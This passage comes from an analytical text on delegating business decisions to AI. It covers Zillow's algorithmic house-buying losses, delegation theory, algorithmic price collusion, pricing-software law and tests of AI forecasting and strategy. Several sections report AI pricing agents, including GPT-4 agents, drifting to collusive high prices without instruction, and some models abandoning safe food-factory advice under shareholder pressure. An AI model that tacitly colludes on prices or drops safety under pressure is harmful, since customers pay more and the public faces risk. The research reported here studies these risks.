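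A bonus will not change an AI's recommendation in this way. Athey and colleagues note that designers can make an AI indifferent to risk and that, once developed, it has no significant effort costs. The firm still has to express the principal's aims in a form the AI can use, through instructions and training instead of a pay scheme. Aims that are hard to reward are usually hard to specify too, so General Electric's division of attention would probably make sense for AI as well.

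Reputation works differently for both the superior and the delegate when the delegate is an AI. Aghion and Tirole describe a superior who builds a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which preserves their initiative on the rest. If the AI's effort doesn't depend on how she treats it, she loses nothing by overruling it on minor matters too. A human manager, however, has a career and savings to protect, which helps make his guarantees believable. An AI has neither, so any guarantee has to come from the vendor or the people who deploy the system. Its track record is also less durable, because the vendor may replace the underlying model without renaming the product.

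A firm can dismiss an AI more easily than a human manager, since it can switch the AI off without notice or severance pay, but finding a better replacement may be harder. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that the vendor fixes much of a commercial model's behaviour through training that the customer can neither observe nor renegotiate. Park calls this stacked delegation: the firm delegates to a system whose limits another company has set. When those limits conflict with the firm's needs, the firm can accept the limits, change vendor or take the AI out of the decision. With a human manager, it could also rewrite the contract.

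Private aims such as perks or promotion don't apply to an AI, but its advice can still lean consistently in one direction. In a March 2026 draft, Park tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model, one from before and one from after it was trained to act as an assistant. He gave them 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is rising but still below the legal limit, and the firm can halt production or keep producing and monitor the contamination. He then repeated each dilemma with added pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors.

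Without pressure, both commercial models chose the cautious or ethical option in every run. Pressure reversed the majority recommendation in 25 per cent of cases for GPT-5 mini and in 1.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the dilemmas where Llama initially leaned towards caution, pressure reversed its recommendation in 67 per cent before the assistant training and 9 per cent after it, which suggests that the training caused much of the rigidity under pressure. When Park asked Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a company, it ranked shareholders first 69 per cent of the time before the same training and 28 per cent after.

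These models were small even when he tested them, and a short added line of pressure is a weak substitute for a real firm's detailed brief. Many boards would also welcome an adviser that refused to sacrifice food safety for good quarterly results. In the terms of the 1997 model, a fixed, known bias is easier to handle than a manager's shifting private interests, because the principal can allow for it. But she has to measure it first, and it is not limited to her firm. If three rival coffee-machine makers consult the same model about Brazil, the same bias affects all three decisions.

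## Prices set by software: Zillow's house purchases and petrol station rivalry

Companies have handed pricing over to software more readily than most strategic tasks, because pricing comes close to meeting the four conditions for delegation. Yet the American property website Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021 on houses it had priced with the help of an algorithm. Software that prices well for its owner can also harm customers, because rivals that each use such software may end up charging more without agreeing to do so.

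### How Zillow's estimates became offers

Zillow has published automated valuations of American homes, called Zestimates, since 2006. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from owners, did light repairs and resold them. According to *Zillow’s $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022), Rich Barton, who became chief executive in February 2019, told investors to expect up to $20 billion a year from the service within three to five years.

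People were heavily involved in setting the first offers. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2021 that Zillow hired local estate agents to price each house, compared their figure with the algorithm's, and had a team in Seattle check the result. Under Barton, the company cut back these checks to make offers faster and more cheaply. Zillow (2021) then announced in February 2021 that the Zestimate itself would be the initial cash offer on eligible homes in more than 20 cities. Claims Journal's *Zillow's Price Estimates Are Now Cash Offers in Homebuying Push* (2021) put the number of such homes at over 500,000. Once an owner accepted, an inspector checked Zillow's information about the house before Zillow paid.

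The announcement gave the Zestimate's median error as 1.9 per cent, but that figure covered homes already on the market, where the asking price is a strong clue. For other homes the median error was 6.9 per cent, and according to Zillow, most of the houses it bought were not yet on the market. On a house worth 350,000 dollars, an error of 1.9 per cent is about 6,700 dollars and 6.9 per cent is about 24,000. Gudigantala and Mehrotra (2024) point out in *When Strength Turns Into Weakness* that Zillow measured its errors against prices on the day of sale, while a firm that resells houses has to forecast the price months ahead.

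In early 2021 Zillow began Project Ketchup, an effort to catch up with rivals such as Opendoor. Gudigantala and Mehrotra report that Zillow prevented its pricing experts from changing the algorithm's valuations and told them to stop questioning the algorithm. Investors who later sued Zillow allege that purchasing managers could still raise offers, and added "overlays" of up to 7 per cent to the algorithm's price. A federal judge summarised these allegations, without ruling on them, in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024). If both accounts are right, human judgement remained in the process mainly as a way to raise offers, since pricing experts could not lower one even if they knew, for example, that the street was noisy.

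### The growth in purchases and the closure

Gudigantala and Mehrotra give these figures for houses bought and sold:

| Period | Bought | Sold |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 686 | 177 |
| 2019 | 6,512 | 4,313 |
| 2020 | 4,162 | 5,337 |
| April to June 2021 | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| July to September 2021 | 9,680 | 3,032 |

Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month. Its inventory, mostly houses, grew from $491 million to $3.76 billion in nine months, according to accounts it filed in November 2021. There were too few builders to repair so many houses, and the investors allege that Zillow made the shortage worse by cutting contractors' rates. Bloomberg Businessweek found that the typical time between buying and selling rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Lambert traced one house near Cincinnati that its owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow bought it for $350,000, asked for $366,000 and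 sold it three months later for $329,000.

On 2 November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce, some 2,000 people. It wrote down the value of its houses by 304 million dollars and expected up to 265 million more in losses the next quarter. Write-downs for the year came to 408 million, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). The division that contained Zillow Offers lost 881 million dollars before tax, while the company's older advertising business made 545 million.

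### Adverse selection

*Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from Darden's business school, names adverse selection as one possible cause of the failure. Adverse selection occurs when one side of a deal knows more than the other and accepts mainly the offers that are too generous. Homeowners know about problems, such as damp cellars and noisy neighbours, that are usually missing from an algorithm's data.

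Suppose a firm's algorithm values each of a group of similar-looking houses at $300,000. It is right on average, but the true values are spread evenly between $270,000 and $330,000, and each owner knows what her own house is worth. To avoid viewings and delays, she will accept up to $10,000 less than that. If the firm offers $300,000, every owner whose house is worth $310,000 or less accepts. The firm therefore buys houses worth $290,000 on average and loses an average of $10,000 per house, before repairs and other costs.

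| Offer | Owners who accept | Average value of houses bought | Gain or loss per house |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 17% | 275 | +5 |
| 280 | 33% | 280 | 0 |
| 300 | 67% | 290 | −10 |
| 321 (a 7% overlay) | 100% | 300 | −21 |

The firm can get more houses by raising its offers, but then loses more on each. Better valuations would solve the problem. If the true values ranged only from 294 to 306, an offer of 296 would win every house and earn 4 on each. Competition makes adverse selection worse, because an owner with several offers takes the highest, which tends to come from the firm that overestimated most. It is hard to tell how much of Zillow's loss came from adverse selection, since its managers were raising offers at the same time.

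### The algorithm's errors and the decision to expand

When he closed the service, Barton blamed the unpredictability of house prices, which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". The models did make serious mistakes early in 2021, when they underestimated how fast prices were rising, so Zillow's offers were too low and owners turned them down. By spring, Lambert reports, the algorithm was predicting prices poorly in an overheated market. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 of Zillow's houses. The overpayment was concentrated in certain cities, which suggests that the valuations themselves were inaccurate in some places.

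People decided how to respond to the weak offers. Zillow raised its bids in the second quarter, soon after its rival Redfin had started to lower its own. "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace," the finance chief, Allen Parker, told analysts in a call covered by The Real Deal (2021). By a rough calculation, overlays of up to 7 per cent could explain a good part of the 304 million dollar write-down, which was about 7.5 per cent of the value at which Zillow would otherwise have carried its inventory. However, the average overlay was presumably smaller, and the write-down also allows for selling costs.

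Gudigantala and Mehrotra argue that Zillow's management was mainly at fault, because rivals bought houses in the same market in 2021 without comparable losses. But Redfin closed its house-buying business in November 2022, and Opendoor lost more than a billion dollars that year, which weakens the argument somewhat. Buying houses by algorithm was risky for every company that did it, and Zillow's rapid expansion led to a loss it was not willing to bear.

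Zillow also expanded faster than it could learn whether its prices were right. Its average profit per house sold was positive from late 2020 until the third quarter of 2021, but that figure left out the thousands of houses still unsold, and overpriced houses take longest to sell. A firm can find out whether it priced one house correctly within about three months. Zillow more than doubled its purchases twice in six months, so it was committing billions of dollars before it had most of the results. On the delegation ladder, the algorithm was at most a bounded operator that priced individual houses, while executives made the strategic decision to buy thousands of them a month.

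In their lawsuit, the investors allege that executives attributed Zillow's growth to better pricing models and strong demand without mentioning the overlays. An appeals court let the case continue as a class action and refused in January 2026 to reconsider (Bloomberg Law, *Zillow Investor Class Rehearing Denial Spurs High Court Question*, 2026). That June, Zillow asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Zillow, 2026). The defendants are the company, Barton, Parker and the former chief operating officer, so delegating the valuations has not protected them from being sued.

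### Delegating against a rival

Zillow's algorithm had to judge what houses were worth. A firm with competitors has another reason to choose its delegate carefully, because rivals react to how they expect the delegate to behave. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed that an owner can earn more profit by appointing a delegate who does not simply maximise profit.

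Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $c$ per unit and choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$. The market price is $a - q_1 - q_2$. Each owner can tell her delegate to maximise profit plus a bonus of $\theta$ for every unit sold, so the delegate behaves as if units cost only $c - \theta$. Delegate 1's best response to the rival's output is

$$q_1 = \frac{a-c+\theta_1-q_2}{2},$$

and the same holds for delegate 2 with the labels swapped. Solving the two equations together gives

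$$q_1 = \frac{a-c+2\theta_1-\theta_2}{3}.$$

A bonus for delegate 1 raises firm 1's output and lowers firm 2's. If only firm 1 offers a bonus, its owner does best with $\theta_1 = (a-c)/4$. If both owners offer bonuses, each chooses $(a-c)/5$. With $a = 100$ and $c = 10$, the results are as follows.

| Who uses an aggressive delegate | Outputs | Price | Profits | Profits in units of $(a-c)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
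| Neither firm | 30 and 30 | 40 | 900 and 900 | 1/9 and 1/9 |
| Firm 1 only | 45 and 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5 and 506.25 | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Both firms | 36 and 36 | 28 | 648 and 648 | 2/25 and 2/25 |

Firm 1 gains from the bonus when only its delegate has one, because firm 2 cuts production to avoid a glut. But firm 2's owner has the same incentive. Against an aggressive delegate with a bonus of 18, she earns 576 with an ordinary delegate and 648 if she matches the bonus. Both owners therefore choose aggressive delegates and end up with less than the 900 they started with, while their customers pay a lower price.

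Price competition can reverse the result. When firms that sell similar but not identical products compete on price, a rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own. An owner then wants a delegate who is known to compete less aggressively. Suppose each firm sells $100 - 2p_1 + p_2$ units, where $p_1$ is its own price and $p_2$ the rival's, and production costs nothing. Ordinary delegates charge 33.3 and earn 2,222 per firm. If each owner penalises its delegate for every unit sold, and sets the penalty that maximises its own profit, the delegates charge 36.4 and earn 2,314 per firm. The firms gain at their customers' expense without agreeing to raise prices.

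Each result holds only if the rival can see the delegate's instructions and believes they will stay in place. A firm can quickly and secretly rewrite an AI agent's instructions, so a rival has little reason to trust them. But a widely sold pricing program with well-known behaviour that customers can't alter could be a more credible commitment than a manager's bonus scheme.

### Petrol stations and learning algorithms

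The best field evidence on rivals that both delegate pricing comes from German petrol stations, which must report every price change to the authorities. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software that learns from data became widely available there in 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly at about the same time: how often it changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

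Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that affect their profits. To account for this, Assad and colleagues used the fact that a station is more likely to adopt when its brand's headquarters promotes the software. In their 2020 working paper, adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average at stations with local competitors, but had no such effect at stations without them. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent if both did. The published version found a similar pattern in areas with three stations. A station's margin is a small part of the pump price, so the percentage increase in the pump price was much smaller.

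Stations without competitors did not gain from the software, which is good evidence that it weakened competition. If it had merely forecast demand better, they should have gained too. The increase began about a year after both stations adopted, perhaps because the algorithms gradually learned not to undercut each other, or because station owners slowly came to trust the software. The main weakness is that the researchers inferred adoption from stations' behaviour, so a brand that changed its pricing policy for some other reason could look like an adopter. Using headquarters' decisions would not remove that error.

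Simulations show how such learning could work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price in each situation and updates only the score of the price it has just tried. Two such programs, neither told to cooperate nor able to communicate, typically earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over normal competition. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several rounds. This makes undercutting unprofitable, as retaliation does in a human cartel. With four programs, the share of extra profit fell to 56 per cent.

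The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this. At ten price changes a day, 500,000 rounds would take about 137 years, although a firm could train its program in a simulation first. The result also depends on how the program is designed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* that prices fell close to the competitive level when a program also worked out what the prices it had not tried would have earned, and updated the scores for those prices too.

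LLMs remove the need for long training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar simulated market and told each to maximise its long-run profit. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging well above the competitive price. They charged more when the prompt warned against undermining profitability than when it mentioned that undercutting a rival usually increases sales, but prices were above the competitive level in both cases. The researchers traced part of the effect to concerns about price wars in the text the agents wrote. An employee may therefore change a firm's pricing by adding one harmless-looking sentence to a prompt.

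Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, and they may behave differently. The simulated market was also unusually favourable to high prices, because it had two identical agents, steady demand and no new competitors. The experiments show that LLM agents can reach high prices without being told to, but not how often they do so in real markets.

### The law on shared pricing software

US competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices. It generally allows them to reach high prices independently by watching each other, so rivals that use separate learning algorithms may break no law even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Prosecutors and legislators have therefore focused on software that several competitors share.

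The leading case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. They also alleged that RealPage made recommendations easier to accept than to reject, for example with a setting that accepted them automatically. On this account, landlords ceded much of the real authority over rents to the software, though they kept formal authority.

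RealPage agreed to settle with the department in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Under the terms, it can't use competitors' current private data to recommend rents, and any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old. It must also redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. Competitors don't break federal law just by using the same pricing software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same program, because the customers who sued did not allege that the hotels had pooled confidential data through it or agreed to follow its advice.

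Several states have gone further:

- **New York** has since December 2025 barred landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law as a restriction on free speech.
- **California** has since January 2026 applied its competition law explicitly to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more firms use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law covers all industries. It forbids using such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its prices, and it makes lawsuits easier to start.
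- **Connecticut** has since January 2026 banned rent-setting software that relies on competitors' private data.

California's definition could cover a general-purpose LLM if two rivals both use it to set prices and feed it competitors' prices. There would still be a violation only if they had made an agreement or someone had coerced them. None of these laws clearly covers the situation in the simulations, where each firm has its own program and the programs learn to keep prices high.

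### When every firm has an AI strategist

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) extends the question from prices to whole business models. In its mathematical model, every firm in a market lets an AI agent choose its strategy. Each agent has a list of possible business models, which may run to trillions, and a set of theories about what results each would produce. In every period, the agent picks the business model with the best forecast, observes the result and updates its beliefs, but it never learns what the alternatives would have earned.

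Neshenko and Ryall prove that such a market eventually reaches a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent's forecasts about what it actually does become almost perfectly accurate, and it makes the best choices according to its forecasts. But its beliefs about options it has never tried can stay wrong indefinitely. Firms may keep launching new products if that is part of their existing business model, but they rarely adopt a business model they haven't used before.

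Their example uses the same market as the table on aggressive delegates, with $a = 100$ and $c = 10$. Each agent can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and its initial profit estimates for these are 837, 778 and 534. Both agents therefore choose 22.5, which is half of what a monopolist would produce. Each earns about 1,013, give or take random noise in the price, so the results seem to confirm the choice. Neither agent ever tries 30, which would earn it 1,125 if the other stayed at 22.5.

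The two delegates here earn 1,013 each because of what they don't know, compared with only 648 each when their owners knew the market and chose the instructions to gain an advantage. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, the threat of retaliation kept the price up. There is no such threat here, so an investigator who looked for punishment of price cuts would find none. The outcome also depends on the agents' starting beliefs. If they had begun by expecting more from 30 units, they could have settled on ordinary competition.

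A manager can restart the learning by adding a business model that was not on the AI's list. Neshenko and Ryall work out when this pays. Let $V$ be the present value of carrying on as before, $\eta$ the chance that a search finds something new, and $s$ the saving it would bring each period. The market takes $d$ periods to settle again, and $\omega$ is the chance that it then returns to comfortable high profits and does not turn fiercely competitive. With a discount factor of $\delta$, a search cost of $K$ and a disruption cost of $\varphi$, the manager should search only if

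$$\eta\,\delta^{d}\,(2\omega-1)\,\frac{s}{1-\delta} > K+\varphi+\eta\,(1-\delta^{d})\,V.$$

The more profitable the status quo, the larger $V$ is and the less reason she has to disturb it. Suppose a firm earns 100 a year and $\delta = 0.9$, so that $V = 1{,}000$. If the market needs three years to settle and $\omega = 0.8$, the new business model has to add about 62 a year to be worth finding, even if the search and the disruption are free. Firms that can borrow cheaply have a higher $\delta$ and are more willing to wait.

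That high threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the successful innovator earns no profit during the $d$ periods of relearning. If the firm in the example kept earning 100 a year during that time, any saving would justify a free search. Many firms could test a new business model in one city while the rest of the company carried on as usual.

The lock-in depends on agents experimenting only when they expect it to be profitable. A firm could tell its AI to test unfamiliar options occasionally on a small scale, and in the example one good test of 30 units could reveal the higher profit. Neshenko and Ryall also assume that only people can notice that the list of options is incomplete. They support this with research on AI's limitations, mostly from 2023 or earlier, and accept that the gap may close. An agent with web access and permission to propose new business models could extend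 its own list, although somebody would have to grant that permission.

Neshenko and Ryall recommend that managers regularly review which business models and measures of success the AI considers, separately from its everyday decisions. Their argument implies that managers are least likely to act on such a review when profits are high. They expect much of the renewal to come from new firms, which have no comfortable position to protect.

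## Tests of AI choosing alone: live ventures, acquisitions and a simulated battery company

The agents in Neshenko and Ryall's market exist only in a mathematical model. Other researchers have given real AI systems strategic tasks to do without human help and compared the results with people's. The findings conflict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 were much better than managers at predicting which new products would attract money, but both did worse than the average business student at running a simulated company for eight years.

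### Agreement with investors

Strategic decisions take years to show results, so Csaszar and colleagues compared an AI model's judgements with investors' opinions in their 2024 study. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, score 138 business plans from a start-up competition. Three to five venture capitalists and other private investors had already scored each plan. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

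Individual investors agreed with one another much less, with a correlation of 0.25. This figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's, because GPT-3.5 was compared with the panel's average, which is steadier than one person's opinion. But if any two investors correlate at 0.25, one more investor would correlate with the average of four others at about 0.38, so GPT-3.5 came closer to the panel's view than a typical investor would have.

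The study did not follow the ventures afterwards, so it measured agreement with investors, not accuracy. A model that shared the investors' taste for fashionable markets would have scored well even if that taste was losing them money. The study's other experiment, in which investors on average preferred AI-written plans to the entrepreneurs' own, has the same limit. In that experiment, GPT-3.5's plans scored higher than those the accelerator had rejected, but no higher than those it had accepted.

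### The Kickstarter tournament

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested how accurately AI models and people could predict fundraising on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money for products still in development. They took 30 American technology projects that were still collecting pledges and asked the models and people which would raise more. Everyone made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results came in.

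Using live projects prevents LLMs from answering from memory, which is a problem in many tests. A model asked to judge a venture from 2019, for example, may have read how it turned out. Every project in the tournament started after the training data of every model ended. The final totals did not exist yet, but running totals did, because all the campaigns had been open for at least two weeks. The researchers therefore gave models and people the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the product's name, the website and the money raised so far.

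Each of 19 models compared all 30 projects in pairs. It judged each of the 435 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time to cancel any preference for the project it read first, making 870 comparisons per model. In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and named a winner. The number of wins determined each project's rank.

Together, 346 managers made the same 870 comparisons, three per person, and the researchers combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without AI or search engines. They were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as investment banking, consulting or venture capital.

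The main measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares a predicted ranking with the actual one. If $d_i$ is the difference between the predicted and actual rank of project $i$, and there are $n$ projects, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. Suppose a forecaster ranks five projects but swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four of the differences are 1 and the other is 0, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. She puts eight of the ten pairs in the right order. Because the differences are squared, one large mistake lowers the score more than several small ones.

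| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The 19 models averaged 0.51, so even a typical model beat the best investor. With only 30 projects, luck could explain some of these results. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Gemini and the best investor about 6 per cent of the time, and one as large as that between Gemini and the managers about 0.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested the models alone on 26 new projects. GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting scored 0.69 and Gemini 0.63, but GPT-5 mini, second to Gemini in the first round with 0.71, fell to 0.49. The models' skill seems real,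 but a firm could not have known in advance which model would come first.

The last column of the table shows how much of the money raised by the five most successful projects went to the forecaster's own top five. This matters more than the full ranking to an investor who can back only a few ventures. Two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 78 per cent of that money. The managers' ranking was close to random overall, but it placed both projects near the top, as did the rankings from 11 of the models. Felin worried that AI would overlook the unusual ventures that become huge successes. Many models found them here, although two gadgets are a very small sample.

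### What the models may have known about crowdfunding

On the study's published list of tournament projects, physical products generally raised far more than apps and software. By a simple count, a forecaster who always picked the physical product, and chose at random when both projects were of the same kind, would put about 69 per cent of the pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor did. The same rule would get about 67 per cent right in the second set of projects.

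Such a rule is easy to spot afterwards, and Gemini clearly outperformed it. But part of the models' lead may come from training on a lot of text about what crowdfunding backers like to buy. The instructions also differed slightly. The models were told to act as expert crowdfunding analysts, while the managers' instructions did not mention crowdfunding, though the summaries did.

One objection is that crowdfunding isn't corporate strategy. The average project raised about $44,000, no rival responded to it, and nobody had to deliver the product for the forecast to be right. Csaszar and colleagues accept most of this and call Kickstarter a "fruit fly" setting, convenient for experiments as the insect is for geneticists. For the coffee-machine maker, the tournament resembles choosing which of 30 designs Brazilian customers would like best, so it is weak evidence about whether an AI should decide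 to build the plant.

### Why adding a person did not help

When the researchers averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation was 0.67, better than the investor's 0.45 but worse than Gemini's 0.74. They call this an "augmentation trap", in which people expect human judgement to improve an AI's decisions, but it can make them worse if the AI is already more accurate.

Some simple statistics explain when the trap closes. If two forecasters' scores have correlations $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ with the outcome and $r$ with each other, the average of their standardised scores has a correlation of roughly

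$$\frac{\rho_1+\rho_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}.$$

Given individual results of 0.74 and 0.45, the combined result of 0.67 implies that $r$ was about 0.58. The investor's predictions mostly reflected the same information as Gemini's, but less accurately. If $r$ had been below about 0.29, the average would have beaten Gemini alone. A person who forecasts less accurately than the AI can therefore still improve its predictions if she has information it lacks. That was unlikely in the tournament, which gave everyone the same summary. A manager who has met the founders or tried the prototype would have information to add.

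The experiment doesn't support a broad warning against adding human oversight to AI decisions, though NYU Stern, the business school where Peterson works, presents the trap as a risk of doing so. Averaging two rankings is a poor imitation of oversight because a good supervisor leaves most recommendations alone and steps in when she finds an error, a fraud or a legal problem. The people in the experiment also decided without seeing the model's analysis, unlike managers who take advice from AI.

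### Predicting the market's reaction to acquisitions

In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) studied whether machine learning can predict how investors will react to an acquisition. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and, unlike an LLM, can't read a business plan. It used 286 variables per deal, such as the target's size relative to the buyer and the share of the price paid in stock. Qu and colleagues trained it on 10,590 acquisitions by listed American companies up to May 2012, then tested it on 2,647 later ones, whose outcomes were not in the training data.

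The model predicted the buyer's abnormal return, which is the percentage change in its share price over the three days around the announcement minus the change expected without the deal. If the shares rise by 3 per cent when general market conditions would have produced a rise of 1 per cent, the abnormal return is 2 per cent.

The model predicted the direction correctly in 57.8 per cent of the test deals. Qu and colleagues compare this with a coin toss, and with the 51.8 per cent of earlier deals that had a positive return. But 57.6 per cent of the test deals had a positive return, so a rule that always predicted a rise would have been right almost as often. The model was more useful for separating better deals from worse ones:

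| Model's prediction | Deals | Positive abnormal return | Average change in the buyer's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | 1,964 | 60% | +$41 million |
| Fall | 683 | 50% | −$20 million |

If buyers had skipped every deal with a predicted fall, they would have avoided a combined loss of about $13.5 billion over ten years. A few very large companies can dominate that total because it multiplies each percentage return by the buyer's market value. The model explained only 4.1 per cent of the variation in returns, which is normal for share-price predictions but leaves most of the outcome of any single deal unexplained.

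The model's task was also easier than a strategist's, because managers had already found the targets and negotiated the deals. The model predicted an average return of 0.66 per cent for the actual deals and 0.56 per cent if the same buyers had bought randomly chosen targets, so by its own measure the managers chose better than chance. Qu and colleagues expect such predictions to complement managers, who have private information about how two companies would fit together. They also accept that a three-day return may reflect investors' mood more than lasting value. A board could use the prediction as a reason to re-examine a deal, but a buyer that let it decide would be choosing deals by investors' predicted initial reaction.

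### AI against professional forecasters

Prediction is also where AI's progress since these studies is easiest to follow. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question, and Metaculus saw no clear trend in the bots' favour over the previous year. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows that the professionals' lead almost disappeared in the January to April 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question.

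The points depend on the logarithm of the probability each side gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is like giving the right answer a 61 per cent chance when the bots gave it 50 per cent, while a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, and ForecastBench is a continuously updated forecasting test. For the comparison, the institute had to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024.

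Dominus (2026) points to another limit in *The Copier Line*. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the test gives forecasters the current market price. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price. An AI forecaster may therefore add little where a market exists. Strategists usually face questions that have no market, such as how many coffee machines Brazilians would buy from a newcomer, so they could gain more from an AI forecaster. But they also have fewer ways to check its forecasts.

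### Eight years at a battery company

A good forecast is only one part of a strategy. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested whether AI could make a series of connected decisions. They used Back Bay Battery, a business-school simulation for teaching innovation, in which the player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At first, about 80 per cent of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from supercapacitors, a newer technology.

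Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a small research budget. Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition reduces sales of the old batteries, which the player cannot fully prevent. Supercapacitors need several years of concentrated research before customers want them, after which sales can grow very quickly. A player who ignores supercapacitors ends up with a shrinking company, but switching too early loses the profits that pay for the research. The board fires the player, ending the game early, if sales fall far short of the forecasts or the company loses money three years in a row.

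Allen and McDonald connected 34 models to the game, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source. Every simulated year, their software sent each model the sales figures, customer preferences and market news that a human player would see. The model replied with 14 numbers and an explanation of its strategy. The researchers compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students from five years between 2018 and 2025.

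Teaching notes for the game are online, so a model might have memorised how to win. The researchers therefore disguised the game by renaming the company "EnergyCo", calling supercapacitors "Quantum Storage Cells" and rewriting the introduction. To check the disguise, they asked six models how to win at Back Bay Battery, and four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials. When they asked about the EnergyCo simulation instead, two models replied that they didn't know it and four made up irrelevant answers.

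This check is reassuring but incomplete, because it used only the new name. A model playing the game also receives the game's structure and figures, which might still be recognisable. The new name could also have affected the decisions, because "Quantum Storage Cell" sounds more speculative than "supercapacitor" and a cautious manager might well spend less on it.

### The composite score

The game has no official winner, so Allen and McDonald combined three results into one score: total profit $P$, total revenue $R$, and revenue from the new technology in the final year $N$. To avoid counting the same money twice, they left $N$ out of $R$. They put each result on a scale from 0 for the worst run to 1 for the best, and took the average:

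$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{P-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}+\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}+\frac{N-N_{\min}}{N_{\max}-N_{\min}}\right).$$

In runs from August 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini came first, followed by its o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. All four beat the student average, which the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had fallen well short of. However, the stronger models of the time, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the students, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, which the researchers ran in December 2025. *BBB Benchmark*, the project's public results page, describes the same pattern of steady improvement followed by a recent decline. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the decline may not have lasted.

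The stronger models usually made good profits but neglected the new technology. GPT-5, for example, proposed pausing all research on it because the results would take too long and the technology did not suit current customers. Allen and McDonald interpret this as a bias towards the existing business, and suggest that training for coding, chat and science may have made the models worse at handling uncertainty.

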